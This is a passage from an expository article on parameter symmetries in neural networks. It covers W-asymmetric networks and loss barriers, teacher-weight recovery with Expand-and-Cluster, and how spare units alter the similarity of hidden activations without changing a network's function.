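The W-asymmetric networks connected better without alignment than standard networks did with it. Lim and colleagues suggest several possible reasons: the alignment may have missed the best permutations, other symmetries may matter, or the W-asymmetric architecture may have other helpful properties.

Another of their experiments supports the last two explanations. They trained models to predict a network's test accuracy from its weights. One of these models is invariant to the order of units by design, so permutation symmetry cannot affect its predictions. Yet the share of variance it explained rose from 0.855 for standard networks to 0.936 for W-asymmetric ones. The trained W-asymmetric networks were also often about as far apart in parameter space as standard networks, so they had not converged to the same weights.

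Bürgin and colleagues then showed that removing the exact symmetry is not enough to lower the barrier. They set the fixed weights to zero, so that each unit lacked a different set of connections. For fully connected networks on MNIST, the barrier stayed high without alignment. Matching reduced it about as well as in standard networks, even though exchanging units was no longer an exact symmetry.

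Units with different connections may still be able to learn the same features. Suppose the inputs always have the form (s, εs, t, εt). To compute [t]₊, a unit that receives only the first and last coordinates needs a weight of 1/ε on the last coordinate, while a unit that receives the third coordinate needs only a weight of 1. If ε = 1, the units can exchange roles without larger weights, but if ε = 0.01, the first unit needs a weight of 100. If training favors small weights, the second unit would then usually be the one to learn this feature.

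Large fixed weights give each unit a preferred role more reliably, provided that the data vary in enough directions. For m units and data with k independent directions, Bürgin and colleagues derive a lower bound on the smallest gap between the fixed parts of two units. It scales as √k · m^(−2/k). They tested the effect of k on artificial data with 64 units, using two pairs of networks for each value:

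| Data directions k | √k · m^(−2/k) | Drop in training accuracy at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 46.4 points |
| 8 | 1.0 | 15.7 points |
| 32 | 4.4 | 6.1 points |

Large fixed weights also lower the barrier by making a ReLU unit's output almost linear in the trainable weights. If the fixed weights dominate the unit's input, the unit is active on nearly the same inputs in both networks, so averaging the weights nearly averages the outputs. Dominant fixed weights also limit which features the network can learn. The success of W-asymmetric networks therefore does not establish that permutation symmetry causes the barriers in standard networks.

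### Recovering a teacher's weights

A more direct test is to generate data with a known network, the teacher, and check whether training recovers its weights. Şimşek and colleagues found that oversized students can fit a small teacher perfectly with units that either copy the teacher's or cancel one another. *Expand-and-Cluster* (2023) therefore trains several oversized students, groups similar units across them, and keeps the groups that recur, since redundant units tend to vary from one student to the next.

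In one test, the teacher had 16 inputs and hidden layers of 8, 4 and 2 units. The network reconstructed from ten students, each eight times as wide as the teacher in every hidden layer, had two extra units in the third layer. For a teacher with two hidden layers, the reconstruction had one extra unit. The reconstructed networks had a loss at least eight orders of magnitude lower than that of the best of ten students trained at the teacher's widths. Those smaller students could have represented the teacher exactly, so their failure came from training.

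This is strong evidence that training can find a teacher's weights up to symmetry and a few redundant units. However, a small network generated the data, as in the experiment by Şimşek and colleagues. On ordinary data, different students may learn different functions.

### Same function, different hidden activations

As noted earlier, a unit with zero outgoing weight can change a network's hidden activations without affecting its output. For example, take a network with one hidden unit, [x]₊, and add a second unit, 10[−x]₊, with outgoing weight zero. For the inputs 1, 2, −1 and −2, we can compare the hidden activations by their dot products:

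| Pair of inputs | One unit | Two units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 and −2 | 0 | 200 |
| the four mixed pairs | 0 | 0 |

In the first network, 1 and 2 are the only pair with similar activations. In the second, the similarity between −1 and −2 is 100 times larger. The correlation between the two columns over all six pairs is −0.19.

Theiss and colleagues show that the parameter symmetries they study affect hidden activations only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features. Each spare unit makes more patterns of similarity possible, until the range reaches a limit that does not depend on the function the network computes. For ten typical inputs with at least nine coordinates, 44 spare ReLU units are enough to bring the correlation between the network's pattern and any chosen pattern arbitrarily close to 1 or −1. Two networks that compute different functions can therefore have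 almost the same pattern.

Training determines how much of this freedom remains. Choosing the smallest weights can remove it. In the example, this would eliminate the second unit, which adds to the sum of squares but contributes nothing to the output. Theiss and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, the resulting pattern of similarity does not depend on the network's width, and each feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the output. Weight decay favors small weights but does not guarantee the smallest ones, so different hidden activations in two trained networks are not enough to show that their functions differ.
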